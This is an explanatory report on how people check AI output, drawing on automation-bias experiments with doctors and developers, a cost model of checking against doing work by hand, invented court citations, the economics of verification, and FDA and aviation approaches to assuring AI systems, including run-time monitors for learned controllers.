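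A more accurate AI can make its reviewer less careful. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched images for certain letters while a simulated AI drew boxes around its suggestions. As the AI became more accurate, people did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

In the earlier calculation, the nurse missed 30% of the AI's errors even as its error rate fell from 10% to 1%. If she instead relaxes as the AI improves and misses 60% of its errors, 0.6% of the accepted doses are wrong, twice as many as if she had stayed alert. Patients are still safer than when the AI's error rate was 10%. Most of the experiments in this section used an AI that was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, so reviewers of a more reliable system may well miss a larger share of its errors than these results suggest.

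Language models' errors are also hard to see. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers who supervise AI agents assume code is correct if it passes its tests. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its answer, and that missing steps are the hardest flaws to detect. A reader may assume the AI left out a step because it was obvious.

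Large errors are easier to catch than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of the planted two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76% of cases, compared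 with 90.5% in the other group. The 76% includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop in the other three was probably about twice as large.

Nobody in this trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made their decisions less accurate than they were with no advice. The same review reports that automation bias increases as an output becomes harder to corroborate, as Fok and Weld's theory would predict.

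The format of AI advice can change how often doctors follow it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. Other radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, which resembles how doctors normally reason. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time, while radiologists who saw the other formats followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time.

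The reasoning may have helped partly because the advice that came with it was better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, although this comparison leaves out many cases where the reasoning could have mattered. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading AI answers removed much of the benefit that less experienced doctors got from AI, and adding the AI's reasoning did not restore it.

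Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have access to it.

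Some results are more encouraging. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who worked with an AI called AMIE made fewer errors overall and usually noticed its fabrications. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, excluding any they missed. One was a feature wrongly attributed to a heart scan report, which a cardiologist could check by reading the report.

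### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, for example by having them decide first or wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so busy staff may be reluctant to use them.

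Cohen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. People got 37% right on their own and 50% right after seeing the AI's answer, although they had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. Seeing an explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. Having people answer before they see the AI's answer therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

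There is better evidence that linked sources help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about a document. Those who saw relevant passages did about as well as those who had the full text, and worked faster. Those who saw an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes. Readers can check an answer against a passage, but an AI's explanation is another claim they have to check. Palod and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kim and colleagues, in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

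Sources help only if people read them critically. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

When Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's uncertainty by displaying the probability of each possible answer, accuracy did not improve significantly on either type of puzzle. Such a display could direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Xu and colleagues found that their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a reviewer who concentrated on its doubtful answers would have missed many of its errors.

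A second AI model can provide a warning when the first doesn't. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. About half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. However, planted errors are a favourable test for this method because the other models are unlikely to share them. The models might share some of ChatGPT's own mistakes, in which case the traffic light would not warn the doctor.

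An AI can also generate arguments against its own answer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both possible answers before the discussion did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but not significantly better overall. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, seeing two candidate answers raised accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. Most of this benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

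*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as reviewers of AI-written clinical notes and found them particularly poor at detecting omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy it tried made them reliable at this. The doctors in Biro's experiment also missed most omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. An AI reviewer may approve a note that leaves out a patient's allergy, and its approval could make the doctor less likely to look for what is missing.

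## When does the cost of checking cancel the gain from using AI?

Checking takes time, and even careful people miss some errors. Using AI therefore helps only if the work it saves outweighs the time spent checking and the harm from missed errors combined.

### A simple model

Suppose a person needs *g* minutes to do a task and gets it wrong with probability *h*, and that an error costs *L*, measured in minutes of work. The expected cost of doing the task by hand is

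*g* + *hL*.

Now suppose the person gives the task to an AI that is wrong with probability *p*. Checking the output takes *c* minutes and misses a share *m* of the errors. If the person finds an error, they do the task by hand. The expected cost is then

*c* + *p*(1 − *m*)(*g* + *hL*) + *pmL*.

The three terms are the time spent checking, the effort of redoing the work when the check finds an error, and the harm from errors that the check misses. For simplicity, the model leaves out cases where the person rejects a correct output.

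In this example, a task takes an hour and the person gets it wrong 0.1% of the time. The AI gets it wrong 10% of the time unless the table gives a different rate. The table shows the expected time in minutes for an error that takes ten hours to fix (*L* = 600) and for one that takes roughly a working year (*L* = 100,000).

| Method | *L* = 600 | *L* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 61 | 160 |
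| AI, with a 10-minute check that misses 5% of errors | 19 | 525 |
| AI, with an instant check that misses 5% | 9 | 515 |
| AI, with a 40-minute check that misses 1% | 47 | 156 |
| AI that is wrong only 1% of the time, with a 10-minute check that misses 5% | 11 | 62 |
| AI, with no check | 60 | 10,000 |

With the ten-minute check, delegating takes less than a third as much time as working by hand when the stakes are low, but more than three times as much when they are high, counting time lost to errors. Making the check instant hardly helps when the stakes are high, because missed errors account for 500 of the 525 minutes. A 40-minute check that misses only 1% of errors makes the total for delegating slightly lower than for working by hand.

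As *L* grows, the comparison depends increasingly on how often each method lets an error through. The person makes an error in 0.1% of tasks, while the AI and the ten-minute check together let one through in 0.5%. For delegation to this AI to be better however high the stakes, the check must miss less than about 0.9% of errors. In safety-critical work, a lower miss rate therefore usually helps much more than a faster check.

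The person's own reliability matters just as much. If they got 1% of tasks wrong instead of 0.1%, the expected total at the higher stakes would be 1,060 minutes for working by hand and 611 for delegating with the ten-minute check. An AI that got only 0.1% wrong would be worth using at these stakes without a check, with an expected total of 100 minutes. But showing that an AI is that reliable takes about 3,000 checked answers without an error, by the rule of three.

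In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a similar model in which workers also choose how hard to check. They find that small differences in checking ability can completely change what a worker should do. The same happens here at the higher stakes, where someone who misses 1.3% of the AI's errors should delegate every such task and someone who misses 1.4% should delegate none.

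Huang and colleagues also show how sensible workers can delegate too much, even without the automation bias seen in experiments. Suppose a hospital loses 100,000 minutes to an error, but the employee who made it loses only 600. The employee saves about 42 minutes per task by delegating with the ten-minute check, while the hospital loses about 365. A better AI can make this worse if it leads people to delegate work they used to do more reliably themselves.

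### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran to test whether AI saves experienced programmers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

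Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Staff's own estimates of time saved may therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to delegate work to AI.

Commentators often cite the trial as evidence of how much time checking takes. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey says the developers were slower largely because they spent their time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Checking accounted for only part of the slowdown. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers with AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If that had taken no time, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI.

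Unreliable output was probably a bigger problem. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If a developer gives whole tasks to an AI and has to redo 56% of them by hand, delegating saves time only if prompting and checking take less than 44% of the time needed to do the tasks by hand. These developers also knew their projects very well, so *g* was unusually small. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to unfamiliar code or new projects.

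METR's first trial also tested tools that are now old. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

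*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of about 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers were most likely to hold back those tasks.

Other measures suggest much larger gains but provide less information about quality. METR (2026) had an AI estimate how long the work in 5,305 records of coding sessions would have taken seven of its staff without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with AI, which METR's researcher treats as an upper limit on the gain. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, infers that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.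 His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before.

That assumption may not hold for the industry as a whole. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Colleagues and users bear the extra reviewing, bugs and incidents, so measuring only how fast the first developer finishes will miss them.

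*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes tracking a "verification tax", which is the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. It warns against simply trying to lower this ratio, because a team can do that by skipping tests or approving code without reading it.

### Invented court citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have often skipped checking whether a cited case exists, though this usually takes only a minute or two. The Hindustan Times reports that by 9 June 2026 a database at the business school HEC Paris listed 1,598 court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier.

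One of them involved Sullivan & Cromwell, among the most prestigious US law firms, which filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in April 2026. According to Legal Cheek, opposing lawyers told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that didn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm apologised to the judge and admitted that it had not followed its own protocols or properly reviewed the citations. The firm then rechecked all its other filings in the matter.

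In the model's terms, *c* was small here and *m* was large. A firm's miss rate has to include the checks that its staff skip, and you can't tell from a written protocol how many those are. The errors also differed in how hard they were to catch. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to notice that a motion misdescribes it.

The firm's opponents ended up doing the checking. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that this is common, and that studies of AI's productivity overlook the judges, teachers, reviewers and clients who have to deal with other people's unchecked output. If those people can't pass the burden back to the sender, the sender has little reason to check. Frey mentions that a federal judge in Texas has responded by requiring lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional research.

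### Will checking limit AI's effect on the economy?

Frey expects the verification tax to hold back productivity across law, medicine, finance and engineering. He contrasts the METR trial with a large study of customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. He attributes the gain partly to the tasks being standardised, which made the answers easier to evaluate.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) turn this idea into a model of the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify, *wt*/*S*, where *t* is the time it takes for the true result to become known, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the checker's pay. A compiler can report a programming error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to turn out well or badly. Experienced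 people check faster but also cost more, so hiring an expert doesn't always make checking cheaper. The two costs divide tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the model, AI labour produces real value only in the safe industrial zone. Companies also use AI in the runaway risk zone, because they gain from the output while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to check, and experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. There is some evidence that people lose skills in this way. The Hindustan Times cites a study of Polish doctors whose unaided detection rate for precancerous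 growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI regularly.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, more AI labour keeps raising output even when people's capacity to verify is fixed, though by less and less. This is weaker than their conclusion that the capacity to verify strictly caps the value AI can create. Effective labour in the model is *N*^(1−α) × (*T* + *sA*)^α, where *N* is people's capacity for steering and checking, *T* is human time spent on measurable tasks, *A* is AI labour and *s* is the share of it that people can verify. If *N* and *s* stay fixed and α is 0.5, a hundred times as much AI labour gives up to ten times as much effective labour. Output would stop growing only if *N* or *s* shrank fast enough to offset the extra AI.

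Part of the conclusion also follows from a definition. In the model, a check such as running a software test is classed as execution instead of verification once a machine can do it, so verification is always the part that people have to do. This definition is reasonable for studying what remains for people, but it can't show that the remaining part will stay large.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) focuses on users not knowing where an AI is reliable. It compares using AI to crossing a bridge whose planks get more dangerous the further apart their supports are. Suppose half the gaps between supports are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though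 the simple average is within their limit.

In the full model, the supports are questions the AI can answer correctly, scattered at random with density λ. The average gap between supports is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is 2/λ long on average. The AI's expected squared error is one sixth of that length, or 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt the AI only if 1/(3λ) is no more than *q*, the error they can tolerate. Low stakes or easy checking make *q* larger. If the stakes rise so that *q* is a tenth as large, the AI needs supports at ten times the minimum density to be worth adopting.

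If users can see which tasks an AI handles reliably, they can use it for those and do the rest themselves, so they benefit from even a poor AI. They could also save time by checking its work less on those tasks. But the experiment by Xu and colleagues showed that an AI's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which tasks those are.

### More proofs than mathematicians can absorb

Machines can already do much of the checking in mathematics, but Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, argues that people will still struggle to keep up. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept it and use it in their work, and eventually putting the most important results into textbooks in a simpler and more general form.

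AI and proof assistants have sped up the first two stages, but the last two depend on a community of people agreeing. Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can explain, referee and absorb them. A website of problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

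Better writing may not make AI proofs easier to check. Tao points out that human authors tend to slow down or apologise where an argument is hard, so readers know where to concentrate. A very polished AI proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a machine has verified the proof.

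This rule is sensible for a journal, but it is stricter than reliance requires. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can use a machine-checked one without understanding its proof, as long as the formal statement is right. Tao's argument shows that AI may add less to human understanding than one would expect from the number of proofs, which is a separate problem from whether we can know the proofs are correct.

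Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof assistant, so a surplus of papers can reduce what people reliably know. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models how this could happen. A journal editor can't see how good a researcher is, but ambitious papers take weaker researchers more effort to produce, so ambition is a useful sign of quality. Once AI makes such papers easy to produce, the editor has to demand even more ambitious ones to tell researchers apart, and these take longer to review. Reviewers spend more of their time on weak work, find reviewing less worthwhile and do less of it. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and can fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge.

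Reviewers were already scarce before AI could write papers. Achim cites data from one large submission system, where people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

### The case that checking will get cheaper too

In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that AI will also take over much of the checking. He suggests that documents will come with a list of properties that several AI models have confirmed, for example that a legal memo's citations are accurate or that a tax return follows each rule. He thinks AI may prove better at refereeing papers than at writing them. If so, unknown researchers could benefit, because readers would need to rely less on an author's reputation.

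He also argues that easy generation and quick checking make each other more valuable. Suppose each of an AI's ideas has a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 hours of work, so an unchecked idea is worth 10 hours on average. If checking an idea takes 20 hours, no idea is worth checking, and a thousand more ideas add nothing. If it takes one hour, each extra idea adds value until one succeeds.

Checking AI output can cost much more than generating it and still leave a large saving over doing the work by hand. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of generating false news articles with AI and having an AI agent fact-check them. For the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. The check cost more than 100 times as much as the article, but far less than a human fact-checker would charge.

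People who use AI often keep most of the time it saves them. In a survey that Achim cites, 54% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent a quarter or less of the saved time checking its output, and the other 46% spent more. Some of the 54% may have checked too little.

In safety-critical work, the value of an AI checker depends mainly on how far it reduces the miss rate. In the earlier example with *L* = 100,000, the person missed 5% of errors and delegating cost 525 minutes. If an AI checker catches four-fifths of the errors the person misses, the cost falls to about 126 minutes, which is less than the 160 minutes for working by hand. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the person and catches only a fifth of them, the cost is still about 425 minutes. Catalini and colleagues warn of a similar problem when one AI checks another, because models with the same weaknesses can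 give people false confidence.

AI has also improved at tasks that are hard to check, where verifier's law predicts slower progress. The First Proof project tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have never posted online, and experts have to referee the written proofs. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at least one of four AI systems available in May 2026 produced an acceptable proof, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

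Such progress lowers *p*, which makes up for an imperfect check. In the table, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time is worth using at the higher stakes even though the check misses 5% of its errors. But someone has to know that *p* is 1%, and on tasks like these the only way to find out may be to pay experts to referee many answers.

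## How do medicine and aviation treat outputs that are hard to check?

Regulators can make developers prove that an AI system works before anyone uses it, or leave the checking to users. For some medical software in the United States, the choice depends partly on whether a doctor can review the reasons for its advice.

### Independent review as a legal test

Under US law, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guide to the exemption that the agency revised in January, explains the four conditions such software has to meet:

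1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

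The fourth condition is a legal test of whether a doctor can check the program's output. FDA illustrates it with two programs that take a patient's diagnosis and demographic details from the medical record, search a database of clinical studies, and rank approved treatments by the results those studies reported. Neither is for urgent decisions. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt, but the one that ranks treatments for depression is a medical device.

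The chemotherapy program describes how its developers selected the studies, identifies the full reports and summarises the strength of each study. It also shows which studies best match the patient and lists each drug's warnings. An oncologist who doubts the first drug on the list can read the closest study and check whether its patients resembled hers and its results support the ranking. The depression program doesn't make the full reports available or show which studies best match the patient, so a psychiatrist can only accept its list or start their own research.

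Under FDA's test, the depression program could be the more accurate of the two and still be the one that needs regulating. This makes sense if doctors review the evidence when they have it. But the condition is only that the software be meant to allow this review, and FDA says just that some developers may need to test whether users can carry it out. In experiments, doctors have often accepted wrong advice that they had the time and training to question. The law does let the government withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health.

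The test may be harder to pass for AI trained on patient records. In another of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program fails because doctors can't tell exactly what information it used, whether its developers tested it on separate and representative data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The program might pass if its developer supplied all of this, but a doctor could still be unable to tell whether a suggestion is right for her patient. Details of the test data are evidence about the program's general accuracy, and a list of influential variables is the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld found seldom lets anyone verify an answer.

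FDA also considers how quickly the doctor has to act. A doctor who must decide immediately can't review the basis of a recommendation, and FDA notes that urgency increases automation bias. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for FDA, contains pairs of example programs that differ mainly in urgency. FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth condition. FDA also does not intend to regulate a program that recommends care for long-term back pain, but this doesn't extend to one that recommends care after an injury that may need immediate treatment.

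FDA makes a further concession that covers the first of these programs. It normally expects exempt software to offer options, but it does not intend to regulate a program that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. A doctor can check whether that antibiotic suits the patient, but it is harder to check that no other would.

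### Authorisation on a track record

Software that fails the test can still reach hospitals if its developer shows FDA that it works. One example is software for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly. FDA's guide classes software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts staff, partly because they would have to act fast. In April 2024 FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals were already using similar tools that FDA had not reviewed.

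A doctor orders the score much as they would a blood test. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, the program uses up to 22 facts about the patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results. It averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, adjusts the result and reports a score from 0 to 100, along with one of four risk categories.

The program also shows how much each fact raised or lowered the score. On a sample screen with a score of 92, a rate of 63 breaths per minute raised it and a white blood cell count of 11.5 lowered it. Doctors usually take a high count as a sign of infection. The display helps a doctor see how the program reached 92, but she can't use it to confirm that the patient has sepsis.

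The FDA therefore relied on evidence about the program's accuracy. Prenosis trained it on 2,366 patients and tested it on 746 others, using three physicians' judgement to establish who had sepsis. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the program gives the patient with sepsis the higher score about 81% of the time. The target was 75%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

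*FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues) reports a likelihood ratio for each category. The ratio is how many times as common that category is among patients with sepsis as among those without. The table shows the chance of sepsis that each ratio implies, assuming for illustration that 20% of the patients tested have sepsis.

| Category | Program's interpretation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sepsis | Died in hospital |
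|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sepsis unlikely | 0.1 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Medium | Sepsis possible | 0.5 | 11% | 1.9% |
| High | Sepsis likely | 2.1 | 34% | 8.7% |
| Very high | Sepsis very likely | 8.3 | 67% | 18.2% |

The categories clearly separate patients by risk, but on this assumption a third of patients in the top category and two-thirds of those in the "sepsis likely" category don't have sepsis. A doctor should treat the score as one piece of evidence among several, and the FDA requires the label to state that nobody should diagnose sepsis from the score alone.

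FDA (2024) set further requirements for this program and any later ones of the same type. Developers must test on representative patients whose data they did not use for training, justify how they decided who had sepsis, and report results for subgroups. They must also monitor whether accuracy changes after release and show that staff can interpret the output correctly. These requirements are close to what London proposed. According to FDA's summary, Prenosis has not validated the score for intensive care units.

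The main test ran the program on data from patients whom doctors had already treated, so it could not show whether patients do better when doctors see the score. This limitation is common. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA had authorised 1,250 AI-enabled devices by 2025, and that developers tested many of them mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA noted that such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions.

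### An exam for generative AI

The ImmunoScore has at most 22 inputs, and its algorithm doesn't change. A language model accepts any question, may answer the same question differently each time, and may change when its developer updates it. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, and requested comments on it.

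Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA considers it impractical to test every possible input. The agency is therefore exploring an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on its clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to generalise. Its developer would then show that it works in realistic conditions. The evidence might come from past patient data, actors playing patients, or a "shadow" trial, in which the device runs during real care without influencing it. For some devices, FDA might want a study of new patients.

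Konrad and colleagues similarly compare AI with surgeons. But an examination can cover only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, and it works partly because people who can answer difficult questions can usually answer easier ones. Language models have much less predictable gaps, so a high score may be weaker evidence about an AI's untested abilities than about a doctor's.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for thorough monitoring afterwards. This would help with rare inputs, which only widespread use is likely to reveal, but patients would bear more of the risk while evidence accumulates. Monitoring also works only if someone can recognise the errors.

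### Tracing every line of code

Aviation authorities examine how engineers built flight-control software, because it acts many times a second, too often for pilots to review each output, and testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It requires more of software whose failure would have worse consequences, with 71 objectives if a failure could cause a crash.

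Suppose a system has to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, such as how often to read the altitude, and then write code for each. Reviewers check that every requirement has code that implements it and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement, so the software shouldn't contain functions nobody asked for.

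Engineers also derive their tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests exercise. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is unnecessary. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can affect the result by itself. The landing-gear warning needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude low and one with only the gear up.

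This process can't show that the requirements were right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The software worked as specified, but the specification allowed it to act on one sensor's reading.

Suppose engineers train a neural network to find the runway in camera images. They can specify how accurate it must be, but they can't break this down into requirements for individual pixels, which is why they use a network. Training sets the network's millions of internal numbers, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the ACAS Xu networks either, although engineers could compare those networks with the table they were trained to imitate.

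Measuring which code the tests run doesn't help much either. A typical network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so a few test images may run all of its code, but the network could still fail on a wet runway at sunset.

### What the aviation authorities propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to replace part of the broken chain with "learning assurance". It developed the idea in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). The proposals cover AI that assists people or works with them, but not yet more autonomous systems.

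For the runway finder, engineers would define the conditions in which it may operate, such as types of runway, weather and light. They would set requirements for the training data and show that the images cover those conditions. They would then test the trained network on separate images and confirm that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did in development. Reviewers could trace requirements to data and test results, but not to individual numbers in the network.

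The hardest step is showing that the data are complete. Engineers can count images taken in rain or at dusk, but they can't list every combination of shadows, tyre marks and reflections that might confuse the network. Learning assurance gives good reasons to expect the network to work in the stated conditions, but it doesn't prove that it always will. EASA therefore also proposes ways to limit the remaining risk, including monitoring the system in operation.

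The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Engineers can assess a fixed system before it flies, but a system that keeps learning may no longer match the version they assessed. The FAA plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first and to work with industry on standards. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers and operators remain responsible for what the AI does.

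### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also let a learned system fly an aircraft without trusting it. In run-time assurance, they add a simple monitor that detects danger and a simple backup controller that can take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version called the Simplex architecture, and ASTM F3269 is a published standard for run-time assurance in aircraft.

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must never cross the boundary of an airport. The system repeats these steps ten times a second:

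1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed from sensors that engineers have verified.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still stop the drone in time if the learned controller did the worst possible thing until the backup took over.
4. If so, the command goes through.
5. If not, the backup takes over and brakes. It returns control only when the drone is safely away from the boundary.

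Say the drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and can speed up or brake at 4 metres per second squared. The backup may need half a second to take over, including the wait until the next check. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates towards the boundary for that half-second, so the drone covers 10.5 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 22² / (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres, so at 20 metres per second the monitor must act at least 71 metres before the boundary.

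This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works or how often it makes mistakes. The trusted base consists of the sensors, the monitor, the switch, the backup and the assumptions about how the drone moves. The monitor needs only a few lines of code and has an exact requirement, so engineers can build it to DO-178C. But if a strong wind halves the drone's braking, the drone needs about 132 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 71 metres would act too late. A more cautious setting would allow for this but also interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

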